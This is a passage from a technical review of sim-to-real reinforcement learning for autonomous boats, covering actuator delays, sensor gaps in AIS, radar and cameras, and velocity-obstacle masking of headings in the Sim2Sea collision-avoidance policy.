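This equals r₀ again at t = 2, so two seconds after the command to stop turning, the boat is turning as fast as before and has swung through more than 40 degrees. Drag makes the real swing smaller, but the bow still swings well past the target. The policy then commands a turn the other way, which also starts and ends late, and the boat begins to weave.

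Inertia causes most of this. Thrusters change a boat's heading only by changing how fast it turns. A boat without inertia would turn only 10 degrees, stopping as soon as its thrusters balanced after one second.

The limit also affects large corrections most. Changing a command from +0.2 to −0.2 takes 0.4 seconds, and a full reversal takes 2 seconds. Once the boat is swinging widely, the policy commands large reversals, which take the longest to complete. A policy trained with the limit can learn to start braking earlier and to avoid such reversals. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation* also gave both policies their previous commands as an input, which provided some information about what the thrusters were still doing. The 2025 policy did not have this input.

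### Errors that did little harm

A delay of 100 milliseconds in the boat's position data made almost no difference to the policy trained with the limit. The training reward discouraged speeds above 0.6 metres a second, and at that speed the boat moves 6 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. The same delay seemed to hurt the policy trained without the limit, which reached 9 targets on the water instead of 11, although a difference of two could be chance.

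Errors in the target's position were just as harmless. Even at fifty pixels, several times the real camera's error, the boat finished an average of 4 centimetres from the target. An error of a few pixels shifts the estimated position of a distant target by a metre or so, but that of a near one by only a few centimetres. The software also drew a new error twice a second, so the policy could correct its course as the boat approached. Collision avoidance lacks this advantage because a vessel has to choose its course while the other ship is still far away and the error is largest.

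A 5.2-kilogram payload placed 10 centimetres off-centre raised energy use on the water by 25 per cent, while the simulator had predicted 9 per cent. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier attribute the difference to drag and shifts in the centre of mass that the model did not capture. The simulated and real disturbances may also have differed. According to the study, the simulation moved the whole craft's centre of gravity sideways by 10 centimetres, but a 5.2-kilogram load in that position on a 36-kilogram boat moves it by little more than 1 centimetre.

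The policy also coped with a weak thruster. Training had varied thruster effectiveness by only 10 per cent, but the boat reached every target with the right thruster's commands cut by 30 per cent. With the commands cut by half, the boat missed one target on the water because the thruster could produce only about 1 newton of reverse thrust, too little for a sharp enough turn. It reached the target on a later pass.

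This result helps explain why feedback can compensate for a weak thruster but not a late one. A weak thruster turns the boat too slowly, but the policy responds to the remaining error by continuing to apply thrust, so the turn takes more time and energy. When the thruster responds late, applying more thrust makes the next overshoot worse.

### How far to trust the ranking

Based on these results, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation* recommends modelling the actuators accurately first and the forces of the water second. It argues that making errors in the target's position more realistic would bring little further benefit. It adds that this order "should not be overgeneralized", since the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the task. But it does recommend the procedure more widely, which is to disturb one part of the system at a time and rank the parts by how much the policy's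 performance drops.

The ranking also depends on the size of each disturbance. The thrusters could lag by up to two seconds, but the position data lagged by only a tenth of a second. If the position data had been a full second late, localisation might have ranked much higher. The Kingfisher is also an old, discontinued model, and another boat's motor controller may have a different limit or none.

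With 15 targets per condition, 11 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 45 to 92 per cent, and 15 successes with a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent. The difference between 14 successes in simulation and 11 on the water could easily be due to chance. The main evidence for the rate limit is the excess rotation, which was about ten times as high without it in both settings, and again when the position data were late.

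Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier also tested only one policy of each kind. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and found similar learning curves, which makes an unlucky training run a less likely explanation, but they never ran the other four policies on the boat.

### Complete missions

The same policy drove the Kingfisher on search missions. A simple program sent the boat along a grid of waypoints and diverted it to any bottle it detected. With five virtual bottles in an area of 15 by 30 metres, the mission took 597 seconds in simulation, and 609 and 589 seconds in two runs on the water. Distances agreed to within about 2 per cent, and the boat reached every bottle.

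With real bottles and the real camera, the boat collected 35 out of 40 by itself. An operator steered it to the other five after wind carried them out of the search area. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier blame the program that chose the targets, which kept no record of a bottle once it left the camera's view. The steering policy had transferred well, but the mission also depended on this program, which was not trained. A matched test of the policy alone would not have revealed the program's weakness.

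### Other ways to handle an unfamiliar boat

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, combined system identification with domain randomisation for the same task. In real-world tests, the combination lowered energy use by 13.1 per cent and time taken by 7.4 per cent. The oscilloscope measurement came later, so a simulator can improve results on the water even if it omits an important delay.

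*Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* built some thruster delay into training from the start. Its simulated thrusters approach the commanded force gradually, with a time constant varied between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds, and its reward penalises abrupt changes in command. The policy also receives five earlier commands. When the boat held position in a river, fitting the simulator to recorded tracks reduced the average heading error from 17.3 to 10.4 degrees. With wider randomisation the heading error was 10.7 degrees, so the harm from randomisation was almost entirely to position.

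The fitting changed the hull and thruster coefficients together. For example, it changed the drag on the hull and raised the estimated efficiency of the thrusters in reverse from 0.44 to 0.54. The river trials therefore cannot confirm that actuators matter more than hydrodynamics.

*Cross-Platform Control* instead trains a policy that estimates the boat's properties while driving it. In the first phase of training, the policy has access to nine numbers that describe the simulated vessel. One is its peak turning acceleration, the largest turning moment its thrusters can produce divided by its yaw inertia. A small neural network converts the nine numbers into a code z. In the second phase, another network is trained to estimate z from the recent history of commands and movements, by minimising |ẑ − z|², where ẑ is its estimate. On a real boat the nine numbers are unknown, so the policy uses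 ẑ.

One such policy steered two craft along set tracks without retraining. Its average position error was up to 58 per cent lower than that of learned policies without this adaptation, and the policy performed nearly as well as an MPC controller tuned for each boat.

The nine numbers do not include actuator delay, so the policy is never explicitly trained to estimate it and has to tolerate whatever delay occurs. The simulation also delays every command by the same amount, whereas the Kingfisher's rate limit hardly affects small corrections. Training on one may not prepare a policy for the other. Running the adaptive policy on a boat with a rate limit would be a useful test.

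### Obstacles and size

None of these policies avoids obstacles. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier call this a significant shortcoming of their work, and they have not yet tested their early work on obstacle avoidance in the field. Away from obstacles, a boat that oscillates wastes energy and misses bottles, but next to a breakwater it could collide, so the success rates above probably understate the harm an actuator error would do there.

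Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) included obstacles in an early project, *Sim-to-Real: Mapless Navigation for USVs*. They trained a policy to navigate without a map, using camera images and lidar, in a simulator that did not compute the forces on the boat. For domain randomisation, they varied the shape, size, colour and position of the obstacles, the sensor noise and the time between decisions. They then applied the method to a real vessel.

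In four simulated scenes, the policy reached its goal in 71 to 86 per cent of runs. A comparison policy, named PPO-UUV after a simulator that does compute water forces, had a success rate within 1 percentage point of this policy's in every scene. This agrees with what Truong and colleagues found on their walking robot, although the policy already failed in at least 14 per cent of simulated runs, so it can't do much worse on the water and still be acceptable.

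Wang and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the policy's commands would vary more smoothly and a low-level controller could follow them more easily. A rate limit should affect smoother commands less, since they contain fewer sudden reversals. In simulation, the change made success more likely in two scenes and less likely in the other two.

Size is the remaining obstacle to applying these results to ships. Cui and colleagues' 17-ton vessel weighs about 475 times as much as the Kingfisher. Under Froude scaling, which naval architects use to compare model ships with full-sized ones, times and speeds grow with the square root of length. If the two boats had the same shape, the larger would be 7.8 times as long, and a two-second lag on the Kingfisher would correspond to 5.6 seconds on the larger vessel. A heavier vessel can therefore tolerate a longer delay before it starts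 to weave. But the larger vessel travels at 10 knots, about three times the 3.3 knots that would correspond to the Kingfisher's 0.6 metres a second. It covers more than 10 metres during a two-second lag, compared with just over one metre for the Kingfisher.

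## Sensor studies: what the vessel fails to see

In the matched trials, software supplied the position of every virtual target, so the Kingfisher never had to find one. A ship in traffic relies on instruments to find other vessels, and they may give the wrong position for a vessel or miss it entirely. Noise added in a simulator reproduces the position errors but not the missed vessels.

### AIS

An AIS position comes from the other ship's own satellite receiver, so it is usually more accurate than a measurement from a distance, but it arrives only at intervals. ITU (2006), an edition of the UN telecommunications agency's technical standard, sets the interval at 2 to 10 seconds for a ship under way with Class A equipment, the type large ships carry. ITU has since revised the standard, but the US Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems (Per ITU-R M.1371 And IEC Standards)*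 gives the same range. Yachts, fishing boats and small commercial craft use Class B, which reports every 30 seconds to 3 minutes, according to *What is AIS?*, a guide from the vessel-tracking company Starboard.

| Vessel | Reporting interval | Distance covered between reports |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, 10 knots, steady course | 10 s | 51 m |
| Class A, 10 knots, turning | 3⅓ s | 17 m |
| Class A, 20 knots, steady course | 6 s | 62 m |
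| Class A, 20 knots, turning | 2 s | 21 m |
| Class B, 10 knots, shortest interval | 30 s | 154 m |

Software can fill the gaps between AIS reports by moving each vessel along its last reported course, which works until the vessel turns. Suppose a yacht with Class B equipment, travelling at 10 knots, starts to turn at 3 degrees a second just after a report. By the next report, 30 seconds later, it has turned 90 degrees and is 113 metres from where the software places it. Cui and colleagues' policy makes 30 decisions in that time. They list asynchronous data among the difficulties of the task but do not say how often AIS reports arrive in their simulator.

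Real gaps between AIS reports can be longer than the nominal ones because the rate of reception depends on antenna height, antenna gain and interference, according to *Data reporting intervals*, a page from a Raymarine equipment manual. The US Coast Guard's *AIS Comparison By Class* lists a transmitting power of 12.5 watts for Class A and 5 or 2 watts for Class B. Small boats therefore send the weakest signals as well as the least frequent ones.

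Many small boats have no AIS. The international requirement covers passenger ships of any size and larger cargo ships. Some EU countries extend it to vessels over 15 metres, including fishing boats, according to the Government of Canada's *How does the Automatic Identification System work on board ships?* A 10-metre boat can often legally sail without broadcasting AIS.

Broadcasts can also be wrong. Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard*, a trade-press article, reports a Coast Guard finding that 50 per cent of US towing vessels were transmitting incorrect AIS data. This does not mean that half of all positions were wrong, and the harm depends on which field is incorrect. A misspelt name does not affect a steering policy, but an error in the antenna's location can matter a great deal, because AIS gives the antenna's position and software uses its distance from the bow and stern to place the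 hull. If an installer records the antenna at the bow of a 200-metre ship when it is at the stern, the software draws the hull 200 metres too far aft.

Some position errors stay the same from one report to the next, so averaging does not remove them. In a report to the Nautical Institute quoted by the shipping news site gCaptain, one mariner attributes such errors to corrections that navigators enter into the satellite receiver on the bridge. AIS then broadcasts every position with the same shift, and a ship at its berth appears in the middle of the harbour. Simulated noise that varies around the true position does not include this error.

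### Radar and cameras

Radar needs no cooperation from the other vessel, but it measures less precisely. *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris, 2024) gives its range as up to 10 nautical miles, with a new scan about every 2 to 3 seconds. The paper describes radar's accuracy as low even at close distances, from several metres to hundreds, because the beam is relatively wide. A 2-degree beam is 65 metres wide at one nautical mile, so two boats side by side and less than 65 metres apart can produce a single echo.

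Waves and rain also reflect radar pulses, and this clutter can look like a boat. If the operator turns up the filter to remove it, the filter may also remove the echo of a small boat.

A radar echo gives a position but no course. To estimate the target's velocity, a tracking program links echoes from successive scans. If each position has a random error of 10 metres and the scans are 3 seconds apart, a velocity calculated from two of them has an error of about 4.7 metres a second, or 9 knots. Fitting a line through 20 scans reduces the error to 0.13 metres a second. But those scans take about a minute, so when the target turns, the estimated course changes late. The program loses the track if the echo disappears for several scans. When two vessels pass close together, it may also attach each echo to the wrong track. The positions stay roughly right, but the program gives each vessel the other's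 speed and course, so a safe encounter can look like a collision, or the reverse.

Cameras can pick up a boat that has no AIS and reflects radar poorly, as long as there is enough light and no glare, rain or fog. Measuring the boat's distance is harder. Lee and colleagues describe pairs of cameras as the cheapest way to do it and the least accurate. A single camera can use the angle between the horizon and the boat's waterline, but small errors in the angle matter more as distance grows. For a camera 20 metres above the water, an error of a tenth of a degree can make a boat 1,000 metres away appear to be at 1,096 metres, and one 2,000 metres away appear to be at 2,423. A ship's rolling and pitching can easily cause an error of that size in the angle unless the software corrects for the motion.

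### Satellite positioning and charts

AIS messages include a flag for the receiver's check on its own accuracy, and the US Coast Guard gives 10 metres as the threshold. If the own ship's position is wrong by that much, everything the software places on the map by coordinates, including the charted breakwater and every AIS target, shifts by 10 metres relative to the vessel. Radar echoes do not shift, because radar measures from the ship itself. A vessel that appears on both AIS and radar may then show up twice, and Cui and colleagues do not describe how their software matches AIS targets to radar echoes.

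Interference can do more damage than ordinary error. Jamming can leave a ship without a position, and a false signal can give it a plausible but wrong one. Either can affect AIS through both the ship's own position and the positions that other ships broadcast.

Converting the coordinates can introduce a further error. Cui and colleagues convert latitude and longitude to flat coordinates with the Mercator projection, which stretches distances by a factor of 1/cos(latitude), or about 15 per cent at 30 degrees north. They describe the resulting coordinates as normalised, but if the normalisation did not remove the stretch, the policy would receive distances that were consistently too long.

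Charts show only what surveyors have recorded and publishers have added. One of the Sim2Sea training maps includes fish farms as rectangular no-go zones. If a farmer at sea added a row of cages after the last chart update, the chart would still show open water. The cages' floats lie low, may reflect radar weakly, and need not carry AIS. Moored barges, lost containers and shifting sandbanks cause the same problem.

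### How Sim2Sea builds its picture

Cui and colleagues combine AIS, radar and charts in two forms. In one, the software uses the coordinates of vessels and coastlines to draw an overhead image centred on the own ship, rescaling it as needed. A small image-processing network converts the image into numbers for the policy.

The second form is a summary of nearby obstacles that has the same length however many there are. It uses a quantity that grows steeply as an obstacle gets closer:

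g(d) = α [2 ln(d/d₀)(d − d₀) + (d − d₀)(1 − d₀/d)].

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d₀ a safety radius and α an adjustable strength. With a safety radius of 100 metres, an obstacle at 50 metres counts 37 times as much as one at 90 metres, and an obstacle at 25 metres counts 3.6 times as much as one at 50. The software combines these values and their directions into one summary for coastlines and other lines, one for vessels and other round obstacles, and one that includes the goal.

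A fixed-length summary suits a neural network, which needs the same number of inputs each time, but it loses detail. If the software adds the directions as vectors, as the description suggests, two boats at equal distances on opposite sides cancel out, and the summary is the same as for empty water. The overhead image still shows both boats. In simulation, versions of the policy without the image earned lower rewards on both maps.

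Self-driving cars often build a similar overhead view by combining camera and lidar data. Cui and colleagues don't combine them because doing so takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable in fog or when the vessel moves violently. Their vessel's cameras instead send live video to a safety operator in the cabin.

This design leaves the policy without any information that its three sources omit. If radar misses a wooden boat that has no AIS, the boat appears in neither the image nor the summary. The action mask also leaves it out, because the mask can block a heading only for an obstacle in the data.

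The sea trials did little to test how the policy handles missing or wrong information about its surroundings. Coastlines and static obstacles came from the simulation map, so an outdated chart could not have affected the result. Cui and colleagues say the data on real vessels came from AIS, so their description gives no evidence that the policy responded to a boat that only radar had detected.

### Noise on a detected obstacle

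Lee and colleagues studied how different amounts of sensor noise affect a policy. They simulated a 175-metre container ship that follows a straight path and has to steer around one stationary obstacle with a 100-metre radius. The ship measures distance with lidar, and for each training episode they chose a noise variance between 0 and 25 square metres, or a typical error of up to 5 metres. They trained two policies in the same way, except that only one received the noise variance as an extra input.

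They then raised the noise until each policy broke a limit. The first policy met both limits up to a variance of 58 square metres, 132 per cent above the highest value in training. Beyond that, it strayed too far from the path before it had detected the obstacle. The other policy came too close to the obstacle at 44 square metres, 76 per cent above the training maximum. The typical error in metres at these two points was 52 and 33 per cent above its training maximum.

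As the noise variance rose from 0 to 50 square metres, the smallest distance measured by the first policy's ship grew from 40 to 58 metres, while the other's fell from 32 to 11. A policy that receives the noise level can learn to leave more room when its measurements are poor.

This depends on an accurate noise level. Lee and colleagues also gave the first policy clean measurements but falsely reported maximum noise. Its rudder commands changed about three times as much as with noisy measurements and a false report of zero noise. On a real ship, software would have to estimate the noise level, and too low an estimate would remove the extra room.

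Lee and colleagues trained one policy of each kind and give results for one obstacle position, without wind or waves. The obstacle was also too large for the lidar to miss. The lidar's 41 beams were about 5.6 degrees apart, so at the full range of 1,341 metres they were sure to hit any round obstacle with a radius above 65.8 metres. But a 10-metre boat could sit between two beams until it was about 100 metres from the lidar. Because the lidar stands amidships, the boat would then be only 14 metres ahead of the bow of a ship travelling at more than 10 metres a second.

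### When the tracking program is overconfident

*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) addresses tracking software that underestimates its own error. The study tracks target ships with a Kalman filter, which predicts each ship's position and corrects the prediction using the next measurement. The filter also calculates how large its error should be, but if its assumptions about the sensor are wrong, the calculated error can be small while the position estimate is far off.

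Their method compares the error the filter reports, P, with an error Q estimated from how badly its recent predictions matched the measurements. The result is a trust factor between 0 and 1:

t = 1 / (1 + ‖P − Q‖).

When the two agree, t is 1. During training, t sets how much each experience counts for the critic, the network that predicts future reward and so determines which actions PPO treats as better than expected. The critic's error for one experience is

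L = ½ t [s + e⁻ˢ(R − μ)²],

where R is an estimate of the reward that followed, μ the critic's prediction, and s the logarithm of the variance it expects. An experience with t = 0.5 has half the usual influence. The aim is to keep the critic from learning false lessons from bad tracks.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated square of 32 by 32 metres, with boats 2 metres long and three to six targets. Each journey lasted about 25 seconds, and they corrupted the measurements for 3 seconds of it. During that time the noise variance was a hundred times higher and each measurement was 2 seconds old, but the filter was still set for normal conditions. A target moving at 1 metre a second would appear, on average, one boat length behind its true position.

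Zhang and colleagues trained five policies with each method and ran each policy through 800 episodes. The full method, which uses both the trust factor and the variance term s, succeeded in 91.4 per cent of episodes, against 86.1 per cent for PPO with the variance term alone and 79.7 per cent for PPO with an ordinary critic, which has neither. The 5.3-point difference between the full method and the variance term alone, which isolates the effect of the trust factor, was not statistically significant. Success rates varied more between training runs with the variance term alone (a standard deviation of 12.6 points) than with the full method (4.2 points). The trust factor may therefore make training more consistent, but five runs are too few to be confident of that. The paper also gives no results for the same scenarios without the corrupted period, so it is unclear how much harm the corruption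 did.

The second part of the method works while the vessel is under way. A safety layer adjusts the policy's thrust and turning commands, and it treats a wider range of directions towards a target as dangerous when the target's position is uncertain. The half-angle of this range is

arctan(e₂ / (d − e₁)) + arcsin(R₀ / (d − e₁)),

where d is the distance, R₀ the safety radius, and e₁ and e₂ the largest plausible errors along and across the line to the target. With their safety radius of 2.2 metres and a target 10 metres away, the half-angle is 12.7 degrees if the position is exact. It grows to 20.5 degrees if both errors can reach 1 metre. The layer then permits some velocities within this range if the boat still has room to brake or turn.

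Across scenarios with three to ten targets, the success rate was 83.6 per cent without a safety layer, 88.0 with an existing type of layer and 93.6 with the new one. Compliance with the COLREGs rose much less, from 49.0 to 52.3 per cent of the encounters that Zhang and colleagues assessed. All target ships held a constant speed and course while moving, so they were easy to track outside the corrupted period.

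### Why noise does not prepare a policy for a missed boat

The filter received a measurement of every target at every step, even during the corrupted period. A target missing from the start would have had no track and no reported error to compare. The formulas would not reveal the missing target. Zhang and colleagues set the trust factor to 1, its highest value, when no tracked target poses a risk, and the safety layer adds no constraint for a boat without a track.

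Noisy measurements still contain information about the boat's position. If ten independent measurements each have a typical error of 5 metres, their average has a typical error of 1.6 metres. A policy trained with such noise can learn to combine observations and keep a wider margin. The Kingfisher tolerated errors of 50 pixels for a similar reason.

If no sensor detects a boat, the policy receives the same observations as it would in empty water, so it acts as if the boat were not there. Training with more noise cannot change this, because the policy has no position to add a margin around.

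Engineers could instead delete targets from the simulated data at random. If a target disappears for a few seconds, a policy that receives past observations, as Cui and colleagues' does, could learn to keep avoiding it. If the target never appears, the policy can at best learn general caution, such as slowing down where small boats are common. The Sim2Sea policy could not slow down because it chose only the heading. Cui and colleagues describe their changes to training observations as "minor random perturbations" and do not mention deleting targets.

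The simulator would also have to delete targets in a realistic pattern. Suppose 30 per cent of boats have no AIS and radar misses 10 per cent. If the two failures were independent, 3 per cent of boats would go undetected. But small boats are less likely to carry AIS and harder to detect by radar. If every boat that radar missed also lacked AIS, the figure would be 10 per cent, and a simulator that deleted AIS and radar targets independently would produce less than a third as many undetected boats as it should.

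### Cameras on a working ship

Cameras could find some of the boats that AIS and radar both miss, and companies already sell systems for this purpose. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, assessed one from Orca AI on a container ship. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta by way of Bar in Montenegro, passing through the crowded Strait of Messina. According to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, the system combines day and thermal cameras and is designed to detect close or faint targets that are "not always visible on traditional systems". The article does not report how many such targets it found on the voyage.

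An assessor from Lloyd's Register was on board, and the evaluation covered detection and how well the system supported the crew. No learned policy steered the ship. The crew could check an alert against the radar or by looking out of the window, but a policy would need training on camera detections, including false ones, before it could use them. The article also relies partly on the vendor, Orca AI, whose co-founder says the trial shows the technology "already delivering measurable value" and cites more than 1,200 vessels that use it.

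Lloyd's Register measured detection by precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. Recall is the relevant measure of missed boats, but Computer Weekly gives no value for either. Both depend on how the assessors determined which objects were really there, and Computer Weekly mentions only "established navigation references". If these were only AIS and radar, a boat absent from both would be left out of the count of real objects, so the system would lose no recall by missing it and would be charged with a false alarm if its cameras detected it. Measuring the benefit of cameras therefore requires an independent record of the surrounding boats, such as one kept by a human look-out.

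## How a velocity-obstacle mask removes unsafe headings

After the sensors detect another vessel, the Sim2Sea mask blocks headings based on that vessel's position and estimated velocity. It uses geometry that Fiorini and Shiller developed for robots and automated cars in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (1998).

### The cone of colliding velocities

We model both vessels as circles. They touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, so we can shrink the own ship to a point and enlarge the target by the own ship's radius without changing when they touch. The enlarged circle has the combined radius R, and its centre is a distance d from the own ship.

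Next, subtract the target's velocity from the own ship's:

v_rel = v_own − v_target.

Seen from the target, the own ship moves in a straight line in the direction of v_rel, and the vessels collide if that line meets the enlarged circle. The limiting cases are the two lines from the own ship that just touch the circle. Each one meets a radius of the circle at a right angle, which makes a right-angled triangle with d as its longest side and R opposite the own ship. The angle β between a touching line and the line to the target's centre is therefore

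β = arcsin(R/d).

Every relative velocity within β of the direct line to the target leads to a collision. These velocities form a cone that widens as the target gets closer. With a combined radius of 30 metres, β is 8.6 degrees at 200 metres and 36.9 degrees at 50 metres.

The cone test extends the closest-point-of-approach calculation from the ship's present velocity to every velocity it could choose. A relative velocity at an angle θ below 90 degrees to the direct line between the vessels brings them within d sin θ of each other, and it lies in the cone when that distance is less than R.

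The own ship controls v_own, which equals v_rel + v_target. Adding the target's velocity to every velocity in the cone shifts the cone without changing its shape, and the shifted cone is the velocity obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, the shift is zero.

The shift can make a safe heading look dangerous. Suppose the own ship steers north at 10 knots, and a target 100 metres away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow, steers west at the same speed. The combined radius is again 30 metres. If the own ship continues north into water that is now empty, the vessels collide after 9.6 seconds. If it could instantly turn towards the target's present position, it would pass behind the target with 38 metres between their centres, because the target would have moved west.

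When there are several obstacles, Fiorini and Shiller choose a velocity outside all of the velocity obstacles. They note that this is conservative. A velocity obstacle includes collisions at any future time, so it rules out a velocity that would hit a distant obstacle even if the robot has plenty of time to change course. They suggest considering only obstacles that the robot would hit within a chosen time, which is the idea behind the mask's safety horizon.

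For a velocity inside the cone, the time to collision is the time it takes the own ship to reach the near side of the enlarged circle:

t = [d cos θ − √(R² − d² sin² θ)] / |v_rel|.

### Choosing a velocity outside the cone

A velocity obstacle only rules velocities out, so a planner needs another rule for choosing among the rest. Fiorini and Shiller tried several on a simulated motorway, where an automated car had to cross from the left lane to an exit on the right past two other vehicles. With a rule that chose the fastest safe velocity towards the exit, the car slowed down to let one vehicle pass and reached the exit in 6.07 seconds. A rule that favoured speed over direction took it in front of both vehicles in 3.56 seconds. When one of the other vehicles went faster, the car missed the exit under this second rule but still avoided a collision.

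Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues (2011), in *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*, ran the method at sea on an unmanned boat. Once a second, their planner checked a grid of 4,096 combinations of speed and heading, which took about a millisecond. It rejected those inside a velocity obstacle and gave each of the rest a penalty, which was higher for velocities that differed more from the one needed to reach the goal and for those with a shorter time to collision. The planner then sent the velocity with the lowest penalty to the boat's controller.

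The planner also widened the velocity obstacle to cover the plausible range of target velocities, because the estimated velocity could be wrong. It treated the added strip as undesirable instead of forbidden, which gave the boat a margin without completely closing off a narrow passage.

Each velocity outside the cone takes the ship past the target on a known side, so Kuwata and colleagues could add the COLREGs to the same diagram. In the crossing example, turning 40 degrees either way narrowly avoids the collision, leaving 34 metres between the ships' centres. But the turn to port takes the own ship across the target's bow, which it must avoid under Rule 15 if circumstances allow. Their planner forbids such velocities when a vessel crosses from the right. Sim2Sea's published mask has no COLREGs test, so it would allow either turn and leave the choice to the policy.

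In tests on the water, the unmanned boat met an 11-metre traffic boat in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters at speeds of 5 to 12 knots. In one run, the traffic boat came from the left and failed to give way, and the unmanned boat made an emergency manoeuvre at close range. The planner did not rely on the traffic boat to cooperate, because the velocity obstacle applies whether or not the other vessel follows the rules. *Safe Maritime Autonomous Navigation With COLREGS, Using Velocity Obstacles* (2014), a longer account, covers experiments with up to four vessels. Kuwata and colleagues believe these were the first on-water demonstrations of autonomous COLREGs manoeuvres without explicit communication between the vessels.

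### The Sim2Sea algorithm

In Sim2Sea, a trained policy takes over the job of choosing, and the velocity obstacle limits its choices. At each step, the program of Cui and colleagues starts with all eighteen headings permitted and checks each one as follows:

1. It converts the heading into a velocity at the ship's speed.
2. It tests whether this velocity lies in the velocity obstacle of any nearby vessel or other round obstacle. If it does, the program calculates the time to collision and blocks the heading if that time is shorter than the safety horizon, T_h.
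3. It projects the ship's track over the same horizon and compares it with each line segment that represents a coastline or breakwater. It blocks the heading if the track comes too close to a segment or crosses one.

The result is a list m of eighteen numbers, with 1 for each permitted heading and 0 for each blocked one.

Cui and colleagues give five control steps as an example value for T_h. At the vessel's rate of one step a second and speed of 10 knots (5.14 metres a second), the mask would cover the next 5 seconds, or 25.7 metres. They do not give the length of a step in the simulator, but one second is plausible. Their policy took an average of 343 steps to finish the harbour task, which at one second per step and 10 knots would be about 1,760 metres, a plausible distance on a map 2,000 metres across.

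The two coastline tests overlap. A track that crosses a breakwater is zero metres from it, so an exact distance test would block the track even without a crossing test. But a program that measured distances only from the ends of the track could miss the crossing. If a 25.7-metre track crosses a long, thin breakwater at the track's midpoint, both ends can be nearly 13 metres from the breakwater. Cui and colleagues do not say how their program measures the distance or how much clearance it requires.

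### An approach to a stationary obstacle

Suppose the vessel is heading straight for a stationary obstacle at 10 knots. The combined radius is 30 metres, each step lasts one second and the headings are exactly 20 degrees apart, with 0° pointing at the obstacle. The mask then changes with the distance to the obstacle's centre:

| Distance | Cone half-angle | Headings in the cone and time to contact | Headings masked |
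|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 8.6° | 0° (33 s) | None |
| 100 m | 17.5° | 0° (13.6 s) | None |
| 50 m | 36.9° | 0° (3.9 s), ±20° (4.3 s) | 0°, ±20° |
| 40 m | 48.6° | 0° (1.9 s), ±20° (2.1 s), ±40° (3.0 s) | 0°, ±20°, ±40° |

At 200 metres, the vessel is on a collision course, but the mask still allows the 0° heading because contact is 33 seconds away. It doesn't block 0° until the vessel is within about 56 metres of the centre, or 26 metres from contact. At 50 metres, the policy can still choose the headings 40 degrees to either side because they are outside the cone.

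The horizon is a time, so the distance at which the mask acts depends on the closing speed. If the obstacle were a ship approaching head-on at 10 knots, the mask would first block 0° at about 81 metres.

The spacing of the headings also affects which ones the mask blocks. If the obstacle lay midway between two headings, the nearest ones would be 10 and 30 degrees to either side. At 50 metres, the mask would block the two at 10 degrees, which would lead to contact in 4.0 seconds. It would allow the two at 30 degrees, although they are also inside the cone, because contact would be 5.2 seconds away. The policy could choose one of them, and the mask could then block it a second later.

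A longer horizon would give earlier warning but would also block more headings. One minute at 10 knots is 309 metres, and in a harbour most headings meet a wall within that distance. The mask would block all of these, even though the vessel could safely follow many of them for a while and then turn. *The Nonlinear Velocity Obstacle Revisited* proposes calculating a minimum horizon for each obstacle, chosen so that the edge of the velocity obstacle conservatively approximates the edge of the region where no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. That region depends on how the vessel moves, whereas the Sim2Sea mask assumes the vessel takes up each new heading immediately. Fiorini and Shiller also excluded velocities that the robot could not reach within the next time step, but the published Sim2Sea algorithm omits this check.

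### From scores to probabilities

The policy network gives each heading a score z, known as a *logit*, which can be any number. Without a mask, the program turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The mask adds one factor:

π_masked(aᵢ) = mᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A blocked heading has m = 0, so its probability is exactly zero. The probabilities of the permitted headings sum to 1 and keep the same ratios to one another as before masking.

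With invented probabilities, the mask at 50 metres would have this effect:

| Heading | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0% |
| 20° to starboard | 15% | 0% |
| 20° to port | 10% | 0% |
| 40° to starboard | 10% | 40% |
| 40° to port | 5% | 20% |
| The other 13 headings together | 10% | 40% |

The mask removes 75 per cent of the probability, so every remaining heading becomes four times as likely. A turn of 40 degrees to starboard stays twice as likely as the same turn to port. But the chance of a turn of 60 degrees or more rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The formula gives no extra weight to the safe heading closest to the one that was most likely before masking, so the quality of the manoeuvre depends on how well the policy has learned to score the alternatives.

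The equations in *Sim2Sea* seem to contain a mistake. They define z as the output of a softmax and then put it through the masked softmax above, although the text calls z a set of logits. If z were a softmax output, its values would all lie between 0 and 1, and no heading could have a probability above about 14 per cent while all eighteen were permitted. A policy that drew headings from these probabilities would steer almost at random. The paper makes more sense if z holds the raw scores.

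The formula also fails if the mask blocks all eighteen headings, because it then divides zero by zero. Many programs avoid the division by replacing each blocked score with a very large negative number, but if every heading is blocked, all the scores are equal and the program picks a heading at random. Cui and colleagues do not describe a fallback for this case, such as stopping or alerting the operator.

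### What a masked policy learns

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that the usual PPO update still improves the policy, even though a mask changes the action probabilities from outside the network.

Their example has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. The program chooses the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the four scores, is then

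(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

The update raises the score of the chosen action and lowers the others. If a mask forbids the third action, the remaining three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The update does not change the forbidden action's score directly, however good or bad the action would have been.

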